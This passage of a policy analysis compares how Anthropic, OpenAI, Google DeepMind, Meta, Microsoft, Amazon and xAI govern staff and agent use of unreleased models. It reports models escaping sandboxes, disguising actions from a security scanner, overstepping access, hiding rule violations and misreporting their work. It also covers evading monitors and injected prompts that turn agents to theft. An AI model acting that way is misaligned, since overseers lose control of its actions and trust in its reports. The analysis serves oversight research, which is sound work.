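The change also fits badly with Anthropic's plan to replace permanent access with temporary access. Temporary access is a good way to reduce insider risk, but everyone who can request it falls into the excluded group. Anthropic could still carry out the plan, and said it would keep improving its protections, but the standard no longer required them to work against the people they were mainly meant to guard against.

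The timing is hard to defend. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but it narrowed the requirement about a week before the company first had to meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version. Even if it would have, a safety standard is less convincing when the company bound by it can relax it at the last moment.

The change also makes the name ASL-3 confusing. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a reader who assumed after May 2025 that ASL-3 matched SL3 would have overestimated Anthropic's commitment. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

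Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried mainly that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's protections for any request, than through theft. A few employees who could steal the weights would therefore not change the risk much.

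Anthropic may be right about which event is more likely, but it underestimates what one thief can do. A single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Unlike a jailbreak, which a company can fix once it finds out, such a leak cannot be reversed. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. Anthropic's argument is stronger for an employee who sells the weights to one buyer rather than publishing them.

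At the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, Anthropic's reason was that AI systems can commit sabotage without being stolen. This supports requiring an affirmative case as well as security, but it is a poor reason to exclude one kind of thief. If theft hardly mattered at this threshold, Anthropic would have had little reason to require ASL-3 security there.

### From ASL-3 to maximal access

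In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends that every developer have security roughly in line with SL4 for models that automate research or could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons.

SL4 looks too low for the second group. Anthropic says developers should be able to protect such a model even from teams backed by the most powerful states. But a model that could automate AI research would be a top-priority target for those states, and RAND's level for top-priority operations is SL5. Anthropic seemed aware of this problem in 2025, when it said its highest research threshold might need more than protection against states.

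Its answer may be that the right level of security depends on who might steal the weights. Under the current recommendation, a developer would not have to defend its weights against anyone bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. This makes sense if the main danger is that a thief will use the model without safeguards, because two companies under the same enforceable rules would have less to fear from each other. Such a regime helps very little against a state that has not accepted its rules.

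Anthropic has also promised to fund "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched the planned projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The projects are useful if nobody yet knows how to reach SL5 without severely hampering a company's research, but they won't protect any weights until they succeed.

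Anthropic now recommends almost the opposite of what it decided about insiders in 2025. Once models can automate research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" would not be significantly more able to cause catastrophic harm. Under the recommendation, developers must also consider that an insider might secretly modify a model, as well as steal one.

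This is a much better standard for internal use because it covers what an insider could do with the model, whereas the 2025 standard covered only whether certain insiders could steal the weights. But even after Anthropic's November determination, its firm security commitment is still tied to ASL-3, which it had narrowed to exclude those same insiders.

### What secure weights leave open

RAND limited its security levels to the theft, copying and imitation of weights. It left out misuse of the ordinary interface and attacks that alter a model, though it recognised that both matter for overall security.

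Even SL5 security might not detect an employee asking the internal version of a model for help with a biological weapon, because the weights stay on the server and the employee uses an approved interface. Good weight security in fact aims to let staff use a model freely, through a copy-resistant interface, without being able to steal it.

An insider can also steal the techniques behind a model without touching the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. RAND lists 44 ways of stealing such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. An agent that does research inside the company would need much of this knowledge.

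Securing the weights helps a little more against a misaligned model. Google says its security measures also protect against a model copying itself out of the company, though it acknowledges that RAND didn't design its security levels for this case. The attackers RAND considered mostly have to break into a company's systems, while an internal agent starts inside them and may already have the credentials it needs. Limits on outgoing network traffic would still slow the agent down if it couldn't change them.

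An agent assigned to edit training code could sabotage its successors without escaping. In April 2026, Google extended its security measures to cover unauthorised modification of weights, which would help if an agent exceeded its permissions but not if it did the damage during an approved training run.

Internal agents can also make theft easier. One of the 38 attack methods RAND lists is prompting a model to run malicious code. An outsider who hid such a prompt in a web page or software package might get a trusted agent to run the code, and so gain access that would otherwise have required bribing an employee.

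The most useful security controls for internal deployment are therefore those that restrict what people and agents can do after they log in. Narrow permissions limit the damage a bad employee or agent can do, and a second reviewer might notice sabotaged code. But companies developed the two-person rule for people, who rarely share the same hidden motive. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, the approval may add very little, because both copies could share the same motive.

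## Staff access before capability assessments are finished

Most of the safeguards in these frameworks start only after a company determines that a model has reached a threshold. A late determination therefore delays the stronger security, safety case or halt that the threshold triggers. Developers usually make external release the deadline for assessing a model, so employees may use it for weeks or months before the assessment is finished.

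### When an assessment is due

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists concrete timelines for testing as a feature that frameworks share, with examples of tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The three main frameworks differ on whether a model must be tested before staff start using it.

| Framework | When the assessment is due | What staff can do before then |
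|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Use the model while the assessment is under way |
| Anthropic 3.4 | In a Risk Report every three to six months, or within 30 days of finding an internal model significantly riskier | Use the model before the finding and during the 30 days |
| OpenAI 2 | Before deployment, which includes internal deployment of "significant agents" | Use models that the framework does not cover |
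| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Before the first external deployment, with lighter tests after training runs | Use the model, except for high-risk work if Google already knows it has reached certain thresholds |

Anthropic's old trigger for assessments, a fourfold increase in effective compute, had the advantage of making them more frequent when progress sped up. Anthropic assumed that effective compute grew about 12× a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about three and a half months.

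A deadline set in months does not adjust to the pace of progress. If that pace doubles, six months between Risk Reports cover as much progress as a year did before. Anthropic can publish a separate analysis sooner, but it first has to notice that an internal model is significantly riskier.

The timing of a capability assessment can affect how closely a developer monitors its staff's use of a model. OpenAI at first required its new monitoring system for Astra only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools after finding that the model might be Critical. The company was already monitoring its internal deployments in other ways.

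### The 2025 survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside experts had tested their models before or after "broad internal deployment". Five companies took part in the survey, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives answers to this question from three of them.

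| Company and model | When outside tests were complete | Longest continuous access for an outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | After broad internal deployment | Two to three weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Before broad internal deployment | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Before, for tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No answer listed | Three to five weeks |
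| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No answer listed | Not given |

OpenAI's answer matters most because some of its outside testers tested for dangers that arise inside a company. METR tested GPT-5 for the ability to automate AI research, for strategic sabotage and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and spreads without permission. Apollo Research tested it for covert and deceptive actions. OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely by the time the outside testers had finished.

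GPT-5 may still have been tested before staff used it widely. The question covered only outside tests, and OpenAI also runs its own. Some outside testing may also have begun by then, because OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave a more reassuring answer but did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot check how good the tests were. OpenAI named nine organisations. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave an answer that suggests a sensible compromise, in which the tests most relevant to internal use come first and the others can wait.

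The Future of Life Institute also asked each company what safety testing it required for broad internal deployment. OpenAI cited its rule that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, need additional safeguards during development, and said it had no such models. Another company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, and a third said it required the same effort as for external deployment.

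A further question concerned safeguards on staff use. Two companies said they restricted access to helpful-only models, the versions without the usual safety training, to staff with a legitimate research need. One also kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, and the other applied filters against misuse. No company ticked the option of analysing all internal use for abnormal activity. OpenAI referred to its previous answer. In November 2026, it said it monitored all internal use involving tools.

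### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model trained to work on a task for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave no date for the pause, but by 20 July some staff had been using the model again for several weeks, so the public learned of the problem only after OpenAI had decided it was under control.

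Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. On another task, it tried to obtain private solutions submitted by other systems and disguised part of what it was doing to get past a security scanner. It told the user that it was doing this.

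OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but over a long session, steps that each look acceptable can add up to a result nobody would have approved.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported, without giving a figure, that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and it judged all the missed actions to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments, but failed.

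Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but argued that it had mostly improved its ability to catch the model getting around restrictions and had not removed the model's motive for doing so. In his view, a company that keeps patching individual failures is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find routes that nobody anticipated. He suggested that the right response to frequent failures might be to abandon the training run and start again, though he acknowledged that this was currently an unreasonably high bar.

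The criticism is not entirely fair, because OpenAI tried to change the model as well as the monitoring. But the replay tested the model and the safeguards together, so it does not show whether the model now tries to break rules less often or just gets caught more often. Only a drop in attempts would make the model safer when a monitor fails.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Before February 2026, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore use coding tools and act with considerable freedom before a full alignment assessment. Anthropic changed this practice for Claude Mythos Preview because training had produced such a large jump in ability that the company worried a misaligned model could damage Anthropic's systems.

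For 24 hours, Anthropic restricted the first usable version to a small testing group and kept it out of tools where it works as an agent, such as Claude Code. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of employees' coding requests, checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology called the new review an important detail that others had overlooked.

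The testers found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or cryptographic keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong.

Staff got access on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. One version published an employee's code-related material on a public website against the employee's wishes. Another, asked to stop a single evaluation, shut down similar evaluations for every user. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and was not pursuing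 a hidden goal.

The review had missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic wrote that when it first deployed these versions internally, "we were not aware of the level of risk" they posed. During training, the model had occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that made a task easier, but Anthropic could not tell from this how it would behave in real work. Its automated auditor also had difficulty imitating very long sessions, and the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

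Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff got access. Until then, the public had no assessment of the strongest model that Anthropic's staff were using. The card contains the alignment assessment and Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any model in its latest Risk Report, but the duty it cited was to publish an updated analysis when it released such a model.

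Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse the tests on earlier versions, and run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use. Its August Risk Report also describes a review before internal deployment, which suggests the practice has continued.

### Whether staff should use a model first

Both cases support starting with limited access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that a company should learn from a small, monitored deployment before expanding it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring internal deployment as one of the ways the company measures alignment. On this view, staff use is part of the assessment, and a company that withheld access until the assessment was finished would lack some of its best evidence.

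Using a model for real work also reduces the risk that it will recognise a test, because an ordinary request from an engineer gives it less reason to suspect one. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

Brief testing can also miss rare failures. Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview hid a rule violation in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, or one in 100,000. If each interaction independently has a probability *p* of containing such a failure, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* interactions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one in 100,000, a team that examined 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and it would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance. Wide staff use can produce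 that many much more easily than a day of testing can.

The same calculation is also the best argument for caution. Those 300,000 interactions would contain three failures on average, so discovering a failure through use means letting it happen. That is acceptable if the damage is a lost batch of evaluations, but much less so if a single failure could corrupt the next model's training.

Some mistakes also cannot be undone. OpenAI's model published its results on the public website, and the company quickly withdrew them. But other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries built on it. Although this information was harmless, withdrawing it quickly would not have been enough if it had been a serious security flaw or part of the model's own code.

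The safety of limited access depends on the monitoring and isolation around it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it later said the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic corrected its risk report on Mythos Preview in April to clarify that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system.

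A company can resolve much of the disagreement by assessing what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Testers can measure hacking or research ability in an isolated environment without giving the whole staff access, and use the results to judge how strong the safeguards need to be. How the model behaves over a long working day is harder to learn from tests alone. A company could therefore finish its capability tests first, then let a small group use the model under close monitoring, and expand access as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. This would delay staff access, but the company would find out whether the model can break out of its sandbox before staff start using it.

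### What the frameworks require before internal use

None of the three frameworks clearly requires a company to assess every frontier model before its staff begin to use it. OpenAI's comes closest. Version 2 requires automated tests of every covered model "prior to deployment", and it covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Together, these provisions require OpenAI to test such an agent before using it.

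Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or tests by outsiders. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later reveal more capabilities.

It is less clear that OpenAI regards this as a rule about internal use. When the Future of Life Institute asked what testing it required for broad internal deployment, OpenAI cited only its provisions for Critical models. OpenAI also does not mention a Capabilities Report or the Safety Advisory Group in its account of pausing the long-running model, although the framework would seem to cover an agent that had solved a famous open problem.

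The required tests would also have been poorly suited to that case. They measure ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the problem was that the model ignored restrictions during long tasks. Anthropic's 24-hour review, by contrast, mainly covers behaviour and the ability to evade safeguards, and does not determine whether a model has reached the thresholds for biological weapons or automated research.

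Google's approval rule for high-risk internal deployment does not fill the gap, because Google relies on the lighter tests, or on its own experience of the model, to tell when approval is needed.

OpenAI reports holding a safety review before a model leaves isolation, and Anthropic reports holding an alignment review. Neither company's framework requires its review, so either company could shorten or skip it for an urgent project. Delay is a weak reason for leaving out such a requirement, since Anthropic's review held up wider use of its most capable model by only one day. A company could promise to hold a review and say who must approve the result without fixing the list of tests in advance. It could reasonably want to keep changing the tests, because the first review missed so much.

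## Frameworks that say little about internal use

The other companies with published frameworks have mostly written less about what their own staff and agents may do with a model. Amazon ties its commitments to public release. Microsoft doesn't say whether "deployment" includes its own use. xAI has a rule broad enough to cover its staff but never mentions them. Meta is now an exception because it defined internal deployment when it rewrote its framework in April 2026. Many of its commitments still begin at release, however.

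Some of these gaps matter more than others. A company that promises safeguards only for public release leaves its staff free to use a model internally without them. If it doesn't define a key term such as "deployment", it can later choose whichever meaning suits it. A broad rule can restrict internal use as tightly as an explicit one, but only if someone inside the company applies it to internal use.

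### Promises that begin at public release

In its February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises that if tests show a model has reached one of three capability thresholds, the model "will not be publicly deployed without appropriate risk mitigation measures". The framework sometimes uses "deploy" without "publicly", but its governance section again refers to models that "may not be publicly released". *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, a report on one of the company's models, also describes the framework as a bar on deployment.

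This wording fits badly with Amazon's threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon would have to add safeguards before offering such a model to the public, but its engineers could immediately use it to develop its successor. Keeping the model from customers would do little to reduce the danger Amazon describes, that automated research could speed up the creation of models that help with weapons and cyberattacks.

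Amazon comes closest to restricting internal use in its security measures. It promises to protect a model's weights and guardrails against "unauthorized access" once it determines that the model has reached a threshold. It already requires engineers to belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token before they can reach model systems or data. It also monitors employees' access to code and documents for unusual patterns. These measures control who can reach a model, but not what an authorised engineer or agent does with it.

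Amazon's leaders should at least know when a model exceeds a threshold, because the company tests models during training and the testing team must report any such model to the senior vice-president responsible for it, the chief security officer and the lawyers. They must approve the safeguards before deployment, but Amazon sets no earlier deadline for internal use. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that Amazon called for rigorous testing in September 2026. A simple first step would be to delete the word "publicly" from its own promise, so that the promise also covers internal use.

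### Deployment without a definition

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company rates its most advanced models low, medium, high or critical for several dangerous abilities. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards "prior to deployment", but the framework does not define deployment.

Microsoft's framework may use "deployment" to mean external deployment. Microsoft refers to models "being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", which suggests that using a model is different from deploying it. Its examples of safeguards also mainly concern customers. They include refusing harmful requests, writing guidance for companies that build on the model, and releasing it first to trusted users.

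Microsoft set its threshold for autonomy fairly low. It rates a model high if the model can do "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans", and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again to make sure its rating has fallen to low or medium. A medium model can do software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person's help with complicated errors.

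If "deployment" included internal use, Microsoft could not let its engineers use an expert-level coding agent until it had lowered the agent's rating. That would be the strictest rule on internal use in any of these frameworks, and it is hard to believe that Microsoft intended it. Refusal training can lower a model's rating for weapons because the model can decline those requests and still be useful, but a coding agent that declines to write code is useless.

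Microsoft can also consider how much a model adds to tools that are already available, including models with downloadable weights. It might therefore give a coding agent a lower rating because similar agents exist. This would be reasonable when assessing misuse by outsiders, but the existence of similar agents has little bearing on how much damage Microsoft's own agent could do to its systems.

Other parts of the framework apply regardless of what "deployment" means. Microsoft runs preliminary tests during initial training, when that training ends, after further training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. They measure general abilities such as reasoning, tool use and software engineering, and a model that does well gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft should therefore have a rough idea of how capable an internal model is, even if it never releases the model.

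Microsoft's security measures also start early. For a model rated high, the company expects to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. One measure limits access to the weights "other than for core research and for safety and security teams". This is the four companies' clearest statement about which employees may access a model above a threshold. But staff can use a model through an interface without access to its weights, and the core researchers, who are most likely to use it to build its successor, keep their access.

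Microsoft's halt clause is broad. If Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. The clause makes no exception for competition and doesn't depend on a threshold. However, Microsoft decides what mitigation is sufficient, and staff would still have the existing checkpoint during a pause in development.

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework added loss of control to the abilities that the company tracks, but Microsoft is still working out how to test for it and what level of risk to accept. The list of changes since the first version, published a year earlier, includes nothing about internal use.

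### A broad rule that never mentions staff

In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to proceed with development, market release "and/or the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable. Because xAI lists use separately from market release, the promise most naturally covers use by its own staff and agents. On that reading, xAI has the broadest rule of the four companies. The rule applies at every stage, whether or not a model has reached a threshold. It is also a halt clause, because xAI may not continue development if it finds the risks unacceptable.

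xAI gives little guidance on applying the rule to internal use. To reduce a risk, it suggests limiting some features to trusted partners, giving app users different features from business customers, or repeating the assessment. None of this helps an engineer decide whether an agent should have access to the training cluster. xAI also sets no threshold for research automation, so nothing in the framework would mark the point at which its Grok models began doing much of the company's research.

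Under one provision that comes closer to covering internal use, xAI "may" run new tests "if the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". Connecting Grok to the code that trains the next Grok would fit this description well, but the tests would still be optional. xAI firmly commits only to completing a full assessment at least once a year and evaluating models before wider deployment. If staff started using a much more capable model shortly after the annual assessment, they could have it for most of a year before the next assessment was due.

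xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative". It measures tendencies such as deception and tests agents in sandboxes, but sets no conditions for taking an agent out of the sandbox and giving it real work. Its security measures include encrypted weights and access based on an employee's role, and it names insiders among the attackers it must consider.

The rule is still firmer than xAI's language in August 2025, when the company described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). xAI wrote the next version, its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), to comply with California law, and the June text borrows heavily from the European Union's code of practice. The broad wording may therefore come more from regulators than from any decision about xAI's own agents.

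### Meta's rewrite

Meta announced its new framework as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the old one (Meta (2026)). This is partly true for internal use. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, treats internal deployment as a type of deployment and defines it as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". It also says that loss of control may be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind.

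Meta rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and may deploy such a model only after confirming that safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". If staff use counts as deployment, staff should have to wait for that confirmation too. But Meta adds that some requirements do not apply to every type of deployment, and it does not list all the exceptions. In biology and chemistry, it promises only that it won't deploy a High model "externally" without strong evidence that the safeguards work.

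Meta's rule for cybersecurity looks firmer. Meta first tests a model on simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High for the planned type of deployment and delays that deployment until Meta has completed harder tests. If applied to internal deployment, this would be one of the few rules in any framework that make staff wait for a capability test before using a model.

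Meta's test is weaker for internal use because it covers the base model without the tools and supporting software that Meta adds when it plans to put the model into a product or offer it to outside developers. Meta's engineers presumably have tools too, so they may be using a more capable system than the one Meta tested.

Meta has also added automated research as a possible cause of loss of control. It worries that AI development could speed up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. If a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours, Meta gives it harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company.

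Meta's other sign of danger is a substantial acceleration in AI progress, which it measures by how quickly a model reaches the top scores on new benchmarks. The model must do so within six months of a benchmark's publication, across several fields, and repeatedly over 18 months. Outsiders could check much of this themselves, whereas Anthropic and Google rely on internal data. But a model might reach a top score quickly because the benchmark was too easy, and the measure cannot show whether Meta's own models caused the acceleration.

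Some of Meta's standards for a model's behaviour are lenient. Meta's example of acceptable results is a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of agent misalignment. If the second figure is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in up to half of them and still meet the standard, and few engineers would want to give such an agent access to training code.

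Meta also changed the required response to a model that reaches the Critical level, from "Stop" in its first framework to "Develop with Mitigations" now. At the same time, it lowered the main standard for its upper levels, so more models can reach them. A model need only "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe rather than "uniquely enable" one.

The new clause is stronger than its heading suggests. Meta promises not to continue developing a Critical model unless it has completed its risk assessments and its safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated". By contrast, OpenAI's halt clause, taken by itself, lets development resume once the company has specified its safeguards. However, Meta's summary table gives a looser condition, that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

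Meta's security rules tighten access to the weights at both High and Critical, but oddly, only at Critical, where the danger is greater, do they qualify this with "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta also explains that strict limits on access are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development needs a larger team to work with the model. Meta would therefore have to give up either the limits or active development, and the reference to what is commercially practicable suggests that it could give up the limits.

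Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and, "as appropriate", to give the relevant authorities a summary, which California law also requires. It will send faster updates if it sees dangerous abilities rising unprecedentedly fast. This commitment is broader than Anthropic's reporting duty because it covers internal use of Meta's frontier models in general. But Anthropic publishes its reports and has a deadline for them, while Meta sets no interval. The public will learn about problems in Meta's internal use mainly from the report that accompanies a model's eventual release.

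### How the frameworks compare

| Developer and version | Names internal use | Duties before release | Halt clause | Research-automation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Yes | Public reports on the riskiest internal models | Delay if Anthropic is well ahead and the risk is significant | Yes |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Security at High; misalignment safeguards for some large-scale internal use | Yes, at Critical | Yes |
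| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | Approval before some high-risk internal use | Further development depends on adequate security | Yes |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | Yes | Access controls; safeguards for further development at Critical; reports to authorities | Yes, until safeguards work | Yes, under loss of control |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | No | Tests from initial training onwards; security | Yes, for development and deployment | Yes |
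| xAI (June 2026) | No, but covers "use" | Risk must be acceptable for development and use | Yes, in effect | No |
| Amazon (February 2025) | No | Tests during training; security | Deployment only | Yes |

METR's survey covers five more developers: the coding startup Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati technology group G42, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Of these, only Magic lists automated research among the dangers it covers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Magic, Naver and G42, but not Cohere or NVIDIA, among the developers that specify how often they evaluate their models. Regular tests could reveal a dangerous ability before release, though they do not by themselves restrict what staff do with the model. All five had published their frameworks by March 2025, when METR (2025) listed the same twelve developers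 as it did nine months later, in December.

Chinese developers are almost absent from these comparisons. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) compared how eight companies identify risks. It listed a framework for each of the five American and British companies, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A company without a listed framework may still take precautions. Z.ai, as noted above, had outsiders run some tests on a model before broad internal use.

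### Why a company might leave internal use out

A company that leaves internal use out of its framework may still address it elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon both have company-wide rules on AI and security, and their employees may face limits that don't appear in a document about extreme risks.

A company may also consider its models too weak for internal use to matter much. An employee planning an attack gains little from the company's model if a better one is on sale elsewhere, and a poor coding agent won't greatly accelerate research. Some developers' models may still be this weak. When Amazon (2026) tested models on software-engineering tasks drawn from its own businesses, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

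This is much less true of Amazon. Its Ergo model, introduced on 1 December 2026, scored 65.4 on the same tasks, compared with 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. On FrontierML, a public machine learning benchmark, Ergo scored 24.5, compared with 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 16.9 for Opus 4.8. The best closed models are still far ahead on both, but Amazon is now closer to one generation behind than to several.

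Anthropic had already thought a sabotage report worthwhile for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Opus 4.8. If Amazon's engineers give Ergo access to important internal systems, Amazon has the same questions to answer. Amazon wrote its framework almost 22 months before introducing Ergo.

Amazon and Meta both intend to catch up. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon was moving resources from a range of models to a single frontier effort. According to Fortune (2026), Meta describes Muse Spark, the model it launched in April, as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it tests its methods on each generation before training a larger one. A company that waits until it reaches the frontier to write rules for internal use will have to write them while its staff are already using the model.

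Plans to publish a model's weights may be another innocent reason for a framework to say little about internal use, though publication doesn't remove every internal risk. Once the weights are public, outsiders can examine the same model that staff use, which Meta argues makes models easier to understand and trust, and an employee with bad intentions has little advantage over anyone else. But only staff have the model before release, and Meta's framework also covers models whose weights it never publishes. Publishing the weights also doesn't protect a company from its own agents, because an internal copy of Ergo might have access to Amazon's code, while an outsider's copy doesn't.

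Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and AI services to other companies, so it is natural for them to think of safety in terms of products and customers. This explains much of the wording in their frameworks. But internal use could also do more harm at a cloud company. Microsoft points out that it runs the infrastructure on which its models train and operate. An agent with broad permissions there might be able to damage systems that many other organisations depend on.

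A cloud company can also use a model it did not build. Microsoft's framework covers another developer's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it substantially, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, or more than a third of 10²⁵ operations if Microsoft doesn't know the original figure. Amazon, Meta and xAI likewise wrote their frameworks for models they develop themselves. If one of these companies bought access to a stronger research agent and used it to help develop the company's next model, its framework would not require it to assess the agent first. The supplier might already have tested the agent thoroughly, but the buyer would decide which files, credentials and training systems the agent could reach.

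## Compliance documents written for California and EU law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second document for regulators and keeping the older framework as a voluntary policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

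Developers have two documents partly because the law and their voluntary policies cover different things. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It leaves the legal definition, which has a much lower threshold, to "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI's compliance document depends on how much computing power went into a model, unlike its Preparedness Framework.

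California can fine a company for breaking its compliance framework, so putting more ambitious promises in a separate document also reduces the company's legal risk. That might encourage bolder promises, but it also makes them easier to drop. When a company materially changes its compliance framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause, which was in the document it had designated as voluntary. It still announced and explained the change.

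The GovAI paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep a single document.

### What California requires a framework to cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

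The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Internal use is therefore never deployment, and the Legislature had to mention it separately. It did so in two of the ten topics that a framework must address:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms"

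Another topic is the security of unreleased model weights against both insiders and outsiders.

The word "including" means that evasion of oversight is only one of the risks covered. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon, evading its developer's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The risk of an employee using an internal model to build a biological weapon would fit this definition even if the model did exactly as it was told.

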